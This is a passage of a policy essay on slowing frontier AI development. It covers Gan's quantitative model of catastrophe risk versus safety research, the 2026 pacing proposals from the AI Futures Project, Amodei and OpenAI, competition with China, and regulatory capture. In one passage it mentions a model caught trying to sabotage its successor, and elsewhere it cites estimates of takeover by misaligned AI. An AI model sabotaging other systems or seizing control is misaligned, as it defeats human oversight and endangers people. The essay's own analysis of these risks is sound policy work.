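Gan's scenario takes its main figures from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The scenario covers the period from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan allows 12 months of delay and caps the hazard rate for the whole industry at 0.049 a month, or a little under a 5% chance of catastrophe each month.

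Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for that ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard almost six times. If a developer used all its computing power for this, each halving would take just under three months, and the whole job at least 17.2 months. There are 30 months available, counting the delay. So if safety research is less than

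17.2 / 30 ≈ 57%

as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan also describes a policy that can keep them if research is somewhat more productive than that. For the first 12 months, the developer stops improving its models and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original development path, a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the scenario, so by then the developer has four times as much. The capability research that would have taken 50% of its computing power now takes 12.5%, and the rest goes to safety.

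The table shows the results. "Productivity" means how much protection each month of safety research brings, as a share of what the scenario assumes.

| Policy | Productivity | Risk of catastrophe | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| One year of safety research first, then all spare computing power | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same policy | 100% | 2% | 13% |
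| Cheapest policy of this kind that meets the ceiling, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

At 69%, the one-year policy only just meets the ceiling. The comparison of 75% with 8% understates the policy's benefit, because the risk at full speed would be even higher than 75% if safety research were that unproductive. Between 57% and 69%, Gan doesn't know whether any policy works.

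Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The loss over five years would still be only 13%, because computing power grows so quickly that most of the value comes near the end of that period.

The results also depend on whether lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of those lessons lose their value as models improve, the one-year policy needs safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. Under Gan's basic assumptions, a one-year pause works best at the start. If half of the lessons lose their value and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time is about nine months in. A later pause still has to begin before the hazard passes the ceiling, because research can't undo a risk that people have already run.

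Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The AI Futures Project guessed that good regulation could lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a one-year pause and calculated that each month of safety research would have to cut all later hazards by 8.3% to give that result. The 8.3% therefore rests on forecasters' judgments, as does the 75%. Gan notes that another group of forecasters put the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Using these figures would lower the risks in the table but wouldn't change the 57% and 69%, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

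### Three proposals from 2026

The AI Futures Project proposes rules that range from simple to difficult. The government could temporarily stop companies from improving their best models. It could then require them to use, say, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, or let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Eventually, it could cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at a level such as 1% a month. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that risk in advance.

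The group prefers a risk cap in principle because it rewards safety directly. A company that caught its model trying to sabotage its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model, whereas a rule about computing power would only make it work more slowly. But a 1% cap allows a great deal of risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

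1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

after 18 months, and about 60% after 30. The AI Futures Project itself calls the threshold "enormously high" and chose it because a lower one might be impossible to meet. Gan points out that a limit on total risk over the whole period would control the final figure more directly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside companies. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, faster and faster. According to *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), the proposed law would require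 a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one.

Such a wait slows development more when models are improving quickly. If a new generation takes six months to build, a 90-day wait lengthens that by at most half. If AI help cuts the build time to one month, the same wait could make each generation take four times as long. In practice the wait would add less, because developers could keep working with older models. The AI Futures Project sees the same advantage in its nine-month rule. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, since the rule would hardly affect the slow progress they expect.

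The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. The limits would resemble the capability thresholds that companies set for themselves, except that rival laboratories would share them.

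| Proposal | What the rule limits | If safety research makes little progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Chance of catastrophe per month | Development slows or stops |
| Amodei | How soon a new model helps build the next | Development continues after each wait |
| OpenAI | How far models exceed human ability | Development stops at the limit |

The last column matters because nobody knows how productive safety research will be. A fixed wait gives companies a predictable schedule but doesn't hold the risk to a set level. The other two rules aim to control the risk however long that takes, so they could lead to very long delays. Amodei's other requirements could partly make up for the weakness of a fixed wait, especially if evaluators find something that justifies extending it.

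### What if a rival doesn't slow down?

A country that slows down may lose its lead to a less careful one. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese models are four to eight months behind American ones. But much of China's progress comes from training models on the output of American models and from using American research. If American companies stopped advancing, the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up. The United States could therefore slow down and speed up again if China came close. A slower pace might even lengthen the American lead if companies used the time to protect their model weights, because theft of the best model would erase the lead at once. China might also slow down for its own safety.

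A year may not be enough, however. In Gan's scenario, a developer that slows down whenever it would otherwise exceed the ceiling finishes 12 months late. The delay grows to 25 months if safety research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that this probably requires an agreement with China. Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

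Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. He would seek cooperation with China on safety while continuing to restrict exports to it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe, and Gan's results show how much depends on that.

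Under an international agreement to limit AI research, countries would keep accumulating computer chips, and if the agreement collapsed, they could use all of them to advance very quickly. To discourage this, the AI Futures Project has proposed an arrangement it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

### The cost of delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Some people fear that slowing development would sacrifice such benefits, and he replies that progress would still seem fast. The AI Futures Project would reserve most computing power for customers, so people could keep using existing models and companies could keep earning money from them. Its plan is therefore much easier to accept than Gan's one-year policy, which cuts customers off.

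Some patients would still die waiting for better models, even though a short delay loses little of the long-run benefit, as Acemoglu and Lensman point out. Suppose a year's delay led to a million deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Someone who believes Gan's figures would readily accept the delay. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI below one in 8,000 would reject it, because no delay could lower the risk by enough. If the year produced no useful safety research, the million deaths would bring no benefit.

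### Can anyone measure the risk?

A monthly risk cap relies on estimates because no one can observe the risk directly. The AI Futures Project would combine several assessors' estimates in a weighted average, using the same weights for every company. As in the earlier example of three experts who disagreed, a single high estimate can dominate such an average, so one assessor could decide whether a company may continue. The group admits that its plan needs competent assessors and that companies would press them to report low risks. Partly for these reasons, it would start with simpler rules and recommends trying them out now.

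Inspectors can check how much computing power a company uses more easily than how dangerous its models are. But they may struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much of the work is both. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results of their required safety research and most of the code. A company that secretly used computing power meant for safety research to improve its models would then bear the full expense and share the benefits with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

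Limits on ability also require a way to measure it. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also expects that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Even so, he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

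### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules serve the companies they are supposed to control, for example by keeping out competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Similar suspicions had arisen in June, when Anthropic called for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that sceptics saw the company as warning about frontier AI while racing to build it.

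Amodei acknowledges the accusation and answers it mainly by saying that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a new example in November. According to Parekh, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, so investors apparently didn't see the delay as much of a sacrifice.

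The charge fits some of the proposed rules better than others. A wait that applies only to the strongest models mostly slows the leading companies, including Anthropic, and gives smaller ones time to catch up. Audits and risk assessments could favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers, unless the law exempts developers whose models are far behind the frontier.

OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that no single laboratory, company or interest group should set the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should make the rules. This reasonably answers the worry that companies will regulate themselves, but companies can still lobby the governments that write the rules. The AI Futures Project adds that a government could also abuse its power by using subjective risk scores to punish a company it disliked. A required share of computing power would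 apply to every company equally, and would make it easier to catch a company that bribed officials to ignore a violation.
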